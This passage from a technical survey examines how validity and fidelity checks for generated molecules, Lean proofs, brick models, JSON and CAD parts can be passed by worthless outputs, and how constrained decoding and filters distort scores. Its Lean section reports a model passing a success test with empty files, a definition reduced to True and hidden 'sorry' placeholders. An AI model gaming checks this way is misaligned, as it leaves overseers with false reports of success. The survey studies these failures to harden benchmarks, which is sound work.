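Testing both checks on known cases would have exposed their problems. The bond-length test is too strict because it rejects some real molecules, and the valency table is too lax because it accepts a carbon atom with three single bonds. The known cases need checking too. Nikitin and colleagues found 272 molecules in GEOM-Drugs that had broken apart during the simulation that produced the data. These molecules made up less than 0.2% of the dataset, but a valency table built from it would have allowed hydrogen atoms with no bonds.

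A check can also repair an output while testing it. RDKit, the chemistry toolkit behind most of these tests, may adjust the number of hydrogen atoms as it processes a molecule, so the result applies to the adjusted version. Correction by the generator's own code can have a much larger effect. *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 99.1% of the polymers generated by a model called DiGress were valid with rule checking, compared with 23.6% without it. A benchmark should score outputs before any repair, or report scores from both before and after.

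### How a worthless generator scores well

Much research on molecule generation has no target. The aim is to produce new molecules that resemble a training set, and the usual scores are validity, uniqueness and novelty. Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018), in *GuacaMol*, a widely used benchmark, define them as follows:

- **Validity** is the share of 10,000 generated outputs that RDKit can parse as molecules.
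- **Uniqueness** is the number of different molecules among 10,000 valid outputs, divided by 10,000.
- **Novelty** is the share of 10,000 different valid molecules that do not appear in the training set.

The benchmark computes each score over its own set of molecules and keeps sampling until that set is full. If only 1% of a generator's outputs are valid, but those are all different and new, it scores 1% on validity and 100% on uniqueness and novelty. The product of the three scores, here 1%, estimates the share of outputs that are valid, different and new, as long as repeats remain rare when the sample grows.

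Brown and colleagues included a baseline that returns random molecules from the training set. It scored 100% on validity, 99.7% on uniqueness and zero on novelty, so the novelty score catches exact copies.

A novelty check that looks only for exact matches does not catch near copies. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz and colleagues, 2019) introduced AddCarbon, a method that adds a single carbon atom to a known molecule. The result is of little use to a chemist looking for new kinds of drug, but it counts as novel because it has no exact match in the training set. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) reports that AddCarbon scored 100% on validity, 99.94% on novelty and 99.86% on uniqueness. The paper lists it beside ten trained models, nearly all of which scored close to 100% on every measure. The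 three scores therefore could not show that any of the models had learned more than how to make small edits.

GuacaMol also compares the overall properties of the generated molecules with those of the training set. This doesn't expose AddCarbon either, because one extra carbon barely changes those properties. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of Renz and colleagues' work, reports that AddCarbon scored 0.871 on one of these comparisons, the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, where 1 is a perfect match. Only one of the trained models scored higher.

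Random outputs can also be hard to tell from those of trained models. In *Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation*, Pölsterl and Wachinger (2019) tested a generator that picks atoms and bonds at random and enforces only the limits on valency. Its uniqueness of 60.9% was the third highest in a comparison with five trained models, and it beat two of them on novelty. These percentages are lower than GuacaMol's would be because Pölsterl and Wachinger divided by a fixed number of molecules. Many of the random generator's molecules were in disconnected pieces, which lowered its validity, but so were 88.2% of those from the trained model NeVAE. Pölsterl and Wachinger concluded that validity, uniqueness and novelty could not clearly distinguish the random generator from trained models.

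They then compared the distributions of ten chemical properties, such as molecular weight, with those of real molecules. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the random generator scored 0.350 and NeVAE 0.457. This kind of comparison can detect random molecules, but AddCarbon's results suggest that it would miss near copies, so a benchmark needs a separate test for each problem.

### Stricter tests for molecules

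These results describe how researchers evaluated generators up to about 2023, and newer evaluations test much more. Buttenschoen, Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Unconditional 3D Molecular Generation Methods*, require a molecule to pass four chemical tests. RDKit must be able to load it and process it, all its hydrogen atoms must be present, and it must be in one piece. Six physical tests follow:

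| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths | Within 25% of the expected range |
| Bond angles | Within 25% of the expected range |
| Aromatic rings | Flat |
| Double bonds | Flat |
| Distance between unbonded atoms | Overlap of no more than 30% |
| Internal energy | No more than 100 times the average for relaxed versions of the molecule |

Buttenschoen and colleagues call these limits generous. When they ran real molecules through the tests, 94.2% of GEOM-Drugs and 98.8% of a database of approved drugs passed. The best of five generators, SemlaFlow, produced molecules that were valid, unique and novel in 87.0% of 100,000 attempts.

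The results depended heavily on whether the outputs were repaired. The generator GCDM had a success rate of 0.2%, mainly because it leaves out some hydrogen atoms. The rate rose to 95.2% when the researchers kept only the largest piece of each output, added the missing hydrogens and relaxed the shape. That is higher than the pass rate of the real molecules in GEOM-Drugs, but it doesn't mean GCDM's molecules were better, since they resembled the real ones less than any other generator's did.

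The novelty test still checked for exact matches. 52.6% of the approved drugs counted as valid, unique and novel because they did not appear in GEOM-Drugs. A program that copied molecules from the drug database would get the same score.

*Zatom-2* (2026) penalizes near copies by measuring novelty as a distance. For each generated molecule, it finds the most similar one in the training set, and the novelty score is one minus the average of these similarities. AddCarbon should score poorly, since each of its molecules is very similar to one in the training set.

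Two other papers count successes more strictly. *Fixed-Dimensional Latent Flow for Generating Variable-Size 3D Molecules* (2026) reports the share of all samples that are unique and novel and pass both RDKit and six physical and chemical tests. A molecule fails if the program cannot compute its energy. *Generative Molecular Morphing for Flexible-Size Design via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) applies up to 12 tests and counts any unavailable result as a failure, so a molecule cannot pass because it crashed the testing software.

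Many of these tests come from PoseBusters, a program for checking molecular structures. *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 generators, describes two more suites, PoseCheck and GenBench3D. Both can also test whether a molecule collides with the protein it is supposed to bind.

Labels such as "valid" still refer to different tests in different papers. *3D Molecule Generation from Rigid Motifs via SE(3) Flows* (2026) points out that RDKit's standard processing accepts molecules in several disconnected pieces. *Zatom-2* checks only the largest piece for validity, and calculates its PoseBusters rate only over molecules that have already passed RDKit. The same set of outputs could therefore have a higher PoseBusters rate in *Zatom-2* than in a paper that counts every attempt.

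### Empty passes in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical definitions and proofs. Everything in a file that compiles has passed Lean's rules, but the file may contain nothing of interest. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) built a system that uses language models to translate theorems from research papers into Lean, and recorded how outputs wrongly passed its success test.

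The original test required only that the file compile. In the first run, all five outputs were empty files, and all passed. Porto then required each file to contain at least one theorem, lemma or definition.

The next faulty file met that requirement by defining "congruent number" with the single word True. A congruent number is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. Porto then changed the prompt to discourage trivial definitions. For the same paper, the model next wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem, and the file passed because a definition alone was enough.

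In a fourth case, the model put "sorry", Lean's placeholder for missing work, inside a definition. The system was supposed to reject files containing this placeholder, but the check works only if it looks in the right place. The experiments on real papers needed only the statement of each theorem, so the system allowed the placeholder where the proof would go. An audit of seven accepted files found one with the placeholder in its central definition. Porto also found files with real content that did not match the original theorem, which is a failure of fidelity.

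These cases come from the development of one system, so they don't measure how common empty passes are in Lean, but they show that the form of a guard matters. The prompt included an instruction to avoid trivial definitions, and no program checked whether the model followed it. Requiring a theorem, instead of accepting either a theorem or a definition, would have caught the file that had no theorem. A model could still satisfy that rule with a theorem stating only that True is true.

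Any fixed minimum has this weakness, because the smallest output that meets it will pass. A minimum based on the target is stronger. If a paper's theorem relies on two definitions, the check can require the theorem and both definitions by name. Singh and colleagues similarly take the number of features in a CAD part from the reference. An item with the right name can still have the wrong content.

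### Vacuity detection

Engineers who verify computer hardware have studied a version of this problem since the 1990s. In model checking, a program examines every possible run of a system, such as a chip design, to see whether it meets a specification. The specification might require that every request eventually receive a response:

G(request → F response)

Here G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A design in which no request ever occurs satisfies the specification, since no request goes unanswered. Engineers say the specification holds vacuously in such a design. This is often a sign of a mistake, such as a wire the designer forgot to connect.

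Vacuity detection finds these cases by changing the specification and running the check again. If "response" becomes "false", the formula is

G(request → false),

which is true only if there are never any requests. A design that passes both versions has passed the original vacuously, because the response made no difference to the result. A working design passes the original and fails the altered version, and the failure provides an example of a run in which a request does occur. More generally, the method replaces one part of a specification with whichever of "true" or "false" makes the whole harder to satisfy. If the specification still holds, that part played no role in the pass.

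The same reasoning applies to any rule of the form "every X in the output has property P". *Zatom-1* (2026), for example, reports the percentage of molecules whose aromatic ring atoms all lie within 0.25 ångströms of a plane. A molecule with no aromatic rings meets that condition automatically. Likewise, a brick model with one brick passes a check for colliding bricks, and a CAD part without holes passes a check for holes that are too narrow.

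For rules like these, the check can detect vacuous passes by recording how many rings, pairs of bricks or holes it examined. A pass with a count of zero is vacuous. Suppose that 60 of 100 parts have no holes, and that 20 of the other 40 have a hole that is too narrow. The rule's pass rate is 80%, but only half of the parts with holes satisfy it.

A vacuous pass is acceptable when the part should have no holes. It becomes an empty pass when the output lacks a feature it should have. If the reference part has four holes and the output has none, a check on the number of features can catch the omission, but the hole-size rule cannot.

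### Testing the check before testing a model

A benchmark builder can find many of these problems without running a model, by submitting outputs that take no skill to produce. Four kinds of these outputs cover the failures described above.

| Test output | CAD | Molecules | Lean | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | A program that builds nothing | An empty string | A file with no declarations | The check requires no content |
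| Minimal | A single cube | Methane, with one carbon atom | A theorem stating that True is true | Very little content is enough |
| Copied | A reference part for another target | A training molecule, with and without an extra carbon | A known theorem unrelated to the target | A system can pass without using the target or making anything new |
| Random | Random boxes joined together | Random atoms and bonds within valency limits | Random statements that compile | The rules alone account for much of the score |

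The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the expected verdict for each test output before running the check. An empty output should always fail, but a cube is a valid solid, and so is a copied part.
2. Add real examples that should pass and examples with one deliberate fault that should fail, such as a carbon atom with three bonds. These show whether the tolerances are too strict or too lax.
3. Run all of them through exactly the same code that will judge the models, including any repair step. Count crashes, timeouts and missing results as failures.
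4. Investigate every verdict that differs from the expected one, and change the check where it is at fault. Where an output passes legitimately but is worthless, another score has to expose it. A copied part, for example, should do badly on fidelity, which needs baselines of its own.
5. Publish the pass rates of the test outputs in the same table as the models' results, with the same denominators.

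If random molecules pass 70% of the time and a model's molecules pass 75% of the time, readers can learn little about the model from its validity rate, but they will only know this if the table includes both rates. The builder should repeat the whole procedure after each change to the check, since in Porto's system every new guard stopped one kind of bad output and let another through.

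## When the decoder or a filter guarantees validity

A validity rate describes a model only if the model's outputs could have failed the check. In many systems they can't, because a decoder blocks every illegal step or a filter discards every invalid output before the benchmark scores it. The score of 100% then describes that software rather than the model. Even a model that gave all tokens the same probability would score 100% with a decoder that enforces every rule, as long as it finished each output.

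Enforcement can also change fidelity, because it affects which valid outputs appear. It may correct a malformed output, or it may turn an error that a program would have caught into one that the program accepts. Errors of the second kind count toward the wrong-but-valid rate, the share of all outputs that pass the validity check but fail the task.

### Token masking

The usual way to enforce a format is constrained decoding, which blocks illegal tokens as the model writes. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure for a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are legal:

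1. A parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that could legally come next.
2. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token in the usual way, for example by sampling, and returns to step 1.

Let p be the model's probability for a token and Zₜ the total probability it gives to the legal tokens at step t. Masking divides the probability of each legal token by Zₜ. The probability of a complete valid output x of T tokens is therefore

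q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

To keep the model's own preferences among valid outputs, each valid output x should have probability p(x)/P(valid), where P(valid) is the total probability of all valid outputs. That divisor is the same for every output, whereas the product of the Zₜ depends on the path the decoder took. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) draw attention to this difference in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and point out that masking can produce grammatical outputs to which the model assigns low probability.

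In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all with equal probability, and the grammar allows only 0s after an initial 0. The 17 legal strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking doesn't affect the first digit, because both 0 and 1 are legal there. Half the strings therefore start with 0, and the mask turns them all into 00000. That string gets a probability of 1/2, and each of the others gets 1/32.

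The error comes from choosing the first digit without looking ahead. A correct decoder would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, without the constraint, would then finish with a legal string. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains this quantity, which Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality. The quantity is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The weights for 0 and 1 as first digits are then 1/32 and 1/2, which gives 00000 the correct probability of 1/17.

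For a real language model, this calculation needs the total probability of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical to compute. Park and colleagues estimate this total from the invalid prefixes in earlier samples, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports that the estimates can take thousands of samples to start converging.

A simpler exact method is to discard each invalid output and start over. It takes 1/P(valid) attempts on average, or about 1.9 for the binary strings. GPT-5.6 Luna without tools produced one valid build in 300 on BrickBench, so this method would need around 300 attempts per valid build even if every prompt were equally hard.

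### Rejection sampling and rollback in brick models

BrickGPT combines masking with two kinds of retry. It writes each brick as a line of text giving its size and position, and a mask keeps the line in the right format. Once a line is complete, a program checks that the brick is one of the eight permitted types, lies inside the grid and does not overlap another brick. If the brick fails, the model draws a new one, which is rejection sampling applied to one brick at a time. Whenever the model repeats a brick that the program has already rejected, the decoder makes the model's choices slightly more random.

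The stability check runs only after the structure is finished, because many good designs are unstable when half built. A program then calculates the forces on every brick. If any brick is unstable, the decoder deletes the first unstable one and all the bricks placed after it, repeats this until the remainder is stable, and continues building from there. This is called rollback. After 100 rollbacks the decoder accepts the structure as it is, which happened for 1.2% of designs. The median design needed two rollbacks and took 40.8 seconds.

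Redrawing a brick until it is legal has the same effect as setting the probability of illegal bricks to zero and rescaling the rest, apart from the change in randomness. Rejection sampling one brick at a time therefore distorts the model's distribution just as token masking does.

Pun and colleagues measured what each mechanism contributes by switching them off on the same 250 prompts:

| Version | Valid | Stable | CLIP | DINOv2 |
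|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mechanism | 37.2% | 12.8% | 0.329 | 0.888 |
| Rejection sampling only | 100% | 24.0% | 0.322 | 0.882 |
| Rejection sampling and rollback | 100% | 98.8% | 0.324 | 0.880 |

The first row shows how often the trained model's outputs are valid with only the format mask applied, so it is the right row for judging what training achieved. A general Llama model that saw five example structures in its prompt was valid on 2.4% of the prompts, but Pun and colleagues ran it without rejection sampling because it triggered too many rejections. Training therefore accounts for the increase from 2.4% to 37.2%, and the decoder accounts for the rest.

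The two similarity scores are slightly lower with enforcement, but Pun and colleagues averaged them over valid builds only, which means 93 builds in the first row and 250 in the others. If the 93 came from easier prompts, the scores would fall even if enforcement did no harm.

*BrickAnything* (Ni, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It generates brick structures from a three-dimensional shape instead of a text prompt, with the same eight bricks and grid size as BrickGPT. Its decoder also redraws illegal bricks, and when a structure is unstable, it goes back to the brick that the first unstable brick was attached to. The paper tests the method on 500 difficult shapes and measures fidelity as overlap, the volume that the output and target share divided by the volume they cover together.

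| Version | Valid | Stable | Overlap, stable builds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 68.6% | 60.6% | 0.602 |
| Illegal bricks redrawn | 100% | 72.0% | 0.597 |
| Illegal bricks redrawn, with rollback | 100% | 82.4% | 0.573 |

Average overlap is about 0.03 lower with enforcement, but this may not mean that enforcement reduces overlap, because the first row averages 303 builds and the last averages 412. If enforcement left the overlap on those 303 shapes unchanged, an average of about 0.49 on the other 109 would account for the whole fall. That is plausible for shapes on which the unassisted model had failed. Comparing the versions on the 303 shapes alone would show whether enforcement lowers overlap, but the published averages don't allow it. A further round of training on preferred builds raised the overlap to 0.586 and stability to 83.4%.

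### Filters favour simple outputs

A filter that discards whole outputs removes a larger share of complex outputs than simple ones, because complex outputs have more chances to fail. Suppose each part of a build fails independently with a probability of 0.01, and one failure makes the build invalid. The probability that a build passes the filter is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if it has 10 parts, and 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, if it has 200.

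If a generator produces simple and complex builds equally often, 52% of its builds are valid. After filtering, 100% are valid, and 0.904/(0.904 + 0.134), or 87%, are simple. The average number of parts falls from 105 to about 35. If simple builds satisfy 30% of the questions about their prompts and complex ones satisfy 80%, filtering lowers the average from 55% to about 36%, although the generator has not changed.

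A filter that drops invalid outputs leaves gaps in the results, mostly for targets that require many parts. A filter that retries until it gets a valid output fills those gaps, but it favours the simplest outputs the generator produces for each target. This bias is harder to notice because no output is missing.

Redrawing one part at a time avoids this effect. The generator replaces only the failed part, not the whole build, so the mix in the example stays even. But the filtered mix, with 87% simple builds, is the one that matches the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. Grammar-aligned decoding is designed to sample from that distribution, so it would also favour simple builds. Correcting the distortion caused by masking therefore does not necessarily improve fidelity, and may reduce it.

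### The Constraint Tax

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how enforcement affects small language models that write JSON, a text format in which programs exchange named fields. A schema specifies which fields the JSON must contain and the type of value in each. The main experiment gave 1,000 problems to each of three models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, whose names end with their sizes in billions of parameters. The problems covered arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds an object, true-or-false logic and choosing the arguments for a calendar tool.

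Each model answered in five ways, for a total of 15,000 generations. The main comparison is between a prompt that asks for JSON and a decoder that enforces a schema with a single answer field:

| Measure | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer accuracy | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong but valid | 49.5% | 88.9% |

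Answer accuracy includes correct answers inside malformed JSON, which another program could not use. The third row excludes those answers, and its difference between 12.0% and 11.0% is within the margin of error. Enforcement made 38.5% more of the outputs valid without increasing the number of usable correct answers. A program that received these outputs would therefore have reported fewer errors but acted on many more wrong answers.

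The result varied by task. In arithmetic, answer accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, but most of the correct answers had been in malformed JSON, and the share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. That share also rose on the logic problems, from 27.2% to 33.3%, still well below the 50% expected from random guessing. In object tracking, where 98.7% of the outputs were already valid, the share fell from 29.0% to 16.5%. The models got almost nothing right on the other two tasks in either mode.

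Enforcement raised SmolLM2's validity by 53.2 points and its wrong-but-valid rate by 37.4, so the share of its outputs that were both valid and correct rose by nearly 16 points. That share fell by 6.1 points for the smaller Qwen model and 12.6 for the larger, so the average in the table combines one large gain with two losses. Ray's headline measure, the constraint tax, is the accuracy lost to enforcement, with any gain counted as zero.

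In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, once with JSON requested in the prompt and once with the schema enforced. Every entry was valid in both modes, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with the schema enforced. All 104 faulty entries in the second mode had the wrong duration, and the only other error was a wrong topic in two of them. One entry gave a duration of 180 minutes when the request was for 30, which a calendar would accept.

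Ray recommends letting the model answer first and applying the format afterwards. In a smaller study of four models, this method produced correct answers 40.7% of the time with 100% validity, compared with 26.8% accuracy for direct enforcement and 31.5% when JSON was requested only in the prompt. The study had only 20 examples per task for each model, and Ray treats it as a guide to design. The calendar test also lists 91.5% accuracy for late formatting, but this is not separate evidence, because a program repackaged the entries from the first mode and the score could not change.

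All of these models are small. Accuracy still fell 15.3 points under enforcement, from 39.0% to 23.7%, for Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model Ray tested. The problem therefore isn't limited to the very smallest models, but we can infer little from this result about models many times larger.

### How much masking alone can change

Masking can explain only some of these losses. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot make a correct answer less likely if the answer satisfies the constraint and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. This follows from the formula for q(x), because each Zₜ is at most 1 and dividing by their product cannot lower the probability. In the binary example, a string that starts with 1 keeps its original probability of 1/32.

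The theorem counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, so it is compatible with Ray's arithmetic result, where accuracy fell only if malformed answers could count as correct.

If a share v of outputs is valid without masking, masking can change any measure of accuracy by at most 1 − v, because it changes only outputs that would otherwise be invalid. Sampling with a mask is equivalent to drawing a token from the model and redrawing only if the token is illegal, so an output that would have been valid anyway stays the same. The same is true if the decoder always picks the most likely token.

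In Ray's main experiment v is 61.5%, so a loss of 8.7 points is well within the limit. In the calendar test v is 100%, so masking should have changed almost nothing, yet accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Object tracking also exceeds the limit: accuracy fell by 12.5 points, and masking could account for about 1.3 of them.

Something else must have differed between the two modes. The prompt may have differed, or the decoder may have enforced stricter rules than the validator applied. The order of fields does not change what JSON means, but enforcement software may allow only one order. A fault in the software is also possible, and would fit the fact that every calendar error involved the same numerical field, whose value the request states outright. Ray's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They show that switching on enforcement can make outputs much worse in practice, but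 the calendar results are not evidence that masking itself makes models worse at their task.

The software did affect some results elsewhere in the study. When Ray repeated the schema test with a second program for running the models, SmolLM2's accuracy changed, but the Qwen results stayed about the same. The second program also needed a patch to work.

### The dispute over structured output

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the argument over whether formats harm reasoning. It compared free text with JSON and other formats on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. But on classification tasks, JSON mode, which makes a model reply in JSON, often matched or beat free text. Tam and colleagues suggest this is because limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

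Part of the loss occurred because, on the task of joining last letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, which then came too late to help. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with a schema that the provider enforced, the differences from free text were small and mixed. Accuracy with the schema was 91.7% on school mathematics, compared with 94.6% for free text, and 86.1% on last letters, compared with 83.1%.

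*Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply from a company that makes structured-output software, objected that the two sides of the comparison had different prompts. One prompt for JSON mode told the model to use "the tool" without describing the tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts and found small gains from structure, such as from 77% to 78% in mathematics and from 73% to 77% on last letters. The last-letter gain is about six answers out of 150. Kurt also showed that scores depend heavily on how answers are extracted from free text, since the same recorded outputs scored 35% with a strict search pattern and 61% with a set of more flexible ones.

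In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder. They ran six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic problems. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss came from asking for the format. Enforcement raised validity from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not raise accuracy. The accuracy figures include correct answers in invalid outputs, so they do not measure how many more usable answers enforcement produced.

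Giving the model room to reason recovered most of the loss. When Lee and colleagues had a model answer in free text and then reformat its answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-step method and worsened in two. In an extreme case reported in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), forcing GPT-4o mini to reply through a function call left it no space for visible reasoning and cut its accuracy on hard mathematics problems to 10%.

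Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement helps when the prompt and expected format are the same with and without masking. They tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some of their constraints used information from the target. For a question with four names, for example, the decoder allowed only four-letter answers. In one comparison, six Qwen models reasoned freely and then formatted the answer as JSON, and this kind of enforcement raised their accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. They also confirmed that reasoning inside JSON often does worse than reasoning in free text, which they attribute to the prompt.

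The two 2026 studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Asking a model to reason inside a format can lower its accuracy, masking alone usually reduces it only slightly, and a constraint that contains information about the correct answer can raise it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) also finds that when the constraint suits the target, the small Gemma-2-2B benefits more than Qwen-2.5-32B.

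Newer commercial models seem to handle formats better. Average scores for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano fell little or not at all when Lee and colleagues asked for a format, and enforcing JSON did not lower them either. The one severe exception came when the decoder made GPT-5.4 nano write its mathematics answers in XML, another structured format, and accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and constraint, so an upgrade can introduce this failure. None of these is among the most capable models of late 2026, but the results suggest that formatting does not have to lower scores.

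*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests six programs that enforce schemas on about 10,000 real schemas and finds gaps in what they support. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) criticizes *JSONSchemaBench* for concentrating on coverage and speed rather than correct content, and scores the values in each field as well as compliance with the schema.

### What to record

A benchmark builder should run each system with and without enforcement, using the same prompts and targets, and publish validity, fidelity and the wrong-but-valid rate for both. If enforcement is an essential part of a system, the enforced result is the right one for comparing products. The result without enforcement shows what the model has learned. Having both results also lets the builder apply the limit discussed earlier. If 95% of outputs are valid without enforcement and accuracy changes by 20 points with it, the builder should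 check for differences in the prompt, the rules or the software before attributing the change to the mask.

Retries should have their own column, with separate counts for redrawn parts, rollbacks and complete restarts. The counts should include retries on targets for which the system never succeeded. Ni and colleagues report an average of 0.42 rollbacks for their full system and 6.75 for a version that orders bricks as BrickGPT does, but these averages cover only stable builds. The second version failed to produce a stable build for 24% of the difficult shapes, so its average omits the rollbacks from those failures. The builder should also state the maximum number of retries and what the system returns at that limit.

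The builder can detect a bias towards simple outputs by comparing the number of parts, or another measure of complexity, before and after filtering. This works only if the builder logs the rejected outputs.

Finally, the report on a benchmark run should identify the enforcement software, its version and the exact schema. Ray would add the model checkpoint, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the hardware and any patches. These details matter because two programs can interpret the same schema differently. The software company .txt describes a case in which a schema calls for a date, the text so far is "2026", and one program allows a slash next while the other doesn't. The company tests this by letting the more permissive program finish the date and then running a separate validator on the result. The same test can show whether outputs with a 100% validity rate obey the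 schema or only one program's interpretation of it.

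## Measuring how closely an output matches its target

A plain block can pass every validity check, so a benchmark also needs a fidelity score that is low when the output doesn't match the target. The choice of score depends on whether the target comes with a reference output. If it does, as with a CAD model of the requested part, a program can measure how far the generated shape departs from the reference. Other targets, such as a prompt for a picture, have many good outputs and no single reference, so a person or a model has to judge the match.

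### Chamfer distance and intersection over union

Chamfer distance compares two surfaces. Let P be a set of points sampled from the output's surface, Q a set sampled from the reference's, and d(p, Q) the distance from p to the nearest point in Q. Then

CD(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σ d(p, Q) + (1/|Q|) Σ d(q, P),

where the first sum runs over the points of P and the second over those of Q. The first term grows when the output has surface that the reference lacks, and the second when the reference has surface that the output lacks. A lower distance means a closer match.

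Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap measure from the BrickAnything experiments. If V and W are the regions that the two shapes fill,

IoU = |V ∩ W| / |V ∪ W|,

which is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for shapes that do not touch.

Suppose the target is a square plate, 100 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a 6 mm bolt hole through its centre. A generator returns the plate without the hole. The hole takes up 28.3 mm² of a 10,000 mm² face, so IoU is 1 − 0.00283, or 0.997.

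Only two areas contribute to the Chamfer distance. On the output, the two discs that cover the ends of the hole have a total area of 56.5 mm², and their points are on average 1 mm from the hole's edge. On the reference, the wall of the hole has an area of 188.5 mm², and its points are on average 2.5 mm from the nearest face of the output. The surface areas of the two plates are about 24,000 and 24,132 mm², so

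CD = (56.5 × 1)/24,000 + (188.5 × 2.5)/24,132 ≈ 0.022 mm.

*Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 600 parts described in text, scales each shape to a unit bounding box and multiplies the distance by 1,000. If the plate's longest side becomes 1, the missing hole adds 0.22 to the scaled distance. The lowest average distance for any model on the benchmark's easiest parts was 44.31.

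The same calculation for other errors gives these results:

| Output | IoU | Chamfer distance × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.000 | 0 |
| No hole | 0.997 | 0.22 |
| Hole 20 mm out of place | 0.994 | 0.44 |
| Correct hole, plate 1 mm too thick | 0.909 | 8.2 |

A plate that is 1 mm too thick would work for many purposes, but it loses more than 30 times as much on both measures as a plate that no bolt can pass through. A misplaced hole also scores worse than a missing one, so a generator can score higher on both by leaving out features it might misplace.

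The table assumes exact surfaces, but Text2CAD-Bench samples 30,000 points per shape. For this plate, a point in one sample would be about 0.45 mm from the nearest point in another, so even a perfect copy would score about 9, some 40 times the penalty for the missing hole. A benchmark builder can measure the score a perfect copy would get by comparing two separate samples of each reference shape.

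Papers also define the measures differently. *Arko-T* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that writes CAD programs, uses prompts from Text2CAD-Bench but squares the distances. On the easiest parts with plain geometric descriptions, it gives GPT-5.2 a Chamfer distance of 6.02 and an IoU of 0.804, compared with 44.31 and 0.59 in the Text2CAD-Bench paper. Squaring cannot explain the difference in IoU. The two papers also align the shapes differently, compare volumes at different resolutions and have the models write for different CAD libraries, so their scores are not comparable. The *Arko-T* paper acknowledges that both measures can look good when individual features are missing.

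Both measures can detect gross failures. Text2CAD, a model built for this task, produced invalid output on at most 11% of the prompts at any difficulty level in Text2CAD-Bench. Most of its programs therefore ran, but the shapes they built bore little resemblance to the ones requested, and its average IoU never exceeded 0.08.

### Checking features, dimensions and function

A test for a 6 mm hole through the centre of the plate would separate usable outputs from useless ones. Two CAD benchmarks add checks of this kind. One has a model look at the part, and the other measures it.

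Text2CAD-Bench uses a vision model, GLM-4.6V, to score outputs for 100 designs from practical uses such as medical devices and consumer products. The model receives eight views of each valid output and scores it from 0 to 10 on overall similarity and on five kinds of feature, including functional features and details. The seven systems tested averaged between 6.9 and 8.3 on similarity, but nearly all their feature averages were between 3 and 5. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest similarity score, 8.26, but scored only 3.46 for details. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rubric for features, since a 5 for features may not mean the same as a 5 for similarity.

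Wang and colleagues restricted these designs to single solid bodies because a judge that sees only the outside of a part cannot check hidden cavities or exact dimensions. One of the systems, GLM 4.7, came from the same family as the judge. Three annotators with engineering backgrounds rescored a subset and found similar trends, with no sign that the judge favoured GLM 4.7.

CADEngBench measures the geometry directly. Besides the checks of dimensions and feature counts described earlier, Singh and colleagues test whether a part behaves like the reference when something changes:

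- **Parameters.** The program changes one named dimension, rebuilds the part at several values, and checks that the intended feature moves and protected features stay the same. Between 6% and 41% of parts passed, depending on the model.
- **Edits.** The model receives an existing part and a request to change it. A hidden measurement checks the change, and others check that nothing else moved. Between 59% and 72% passed.
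- **Function.** For 164 parts, a simulation applies the same material, supports and loads to the generated and reference parts.

The simulation uses finite element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces and calculates how they deform. For a quantity q, such as peak stress or displacement, the difference is essentially

δ = |log(q_generated / q_reference)|,

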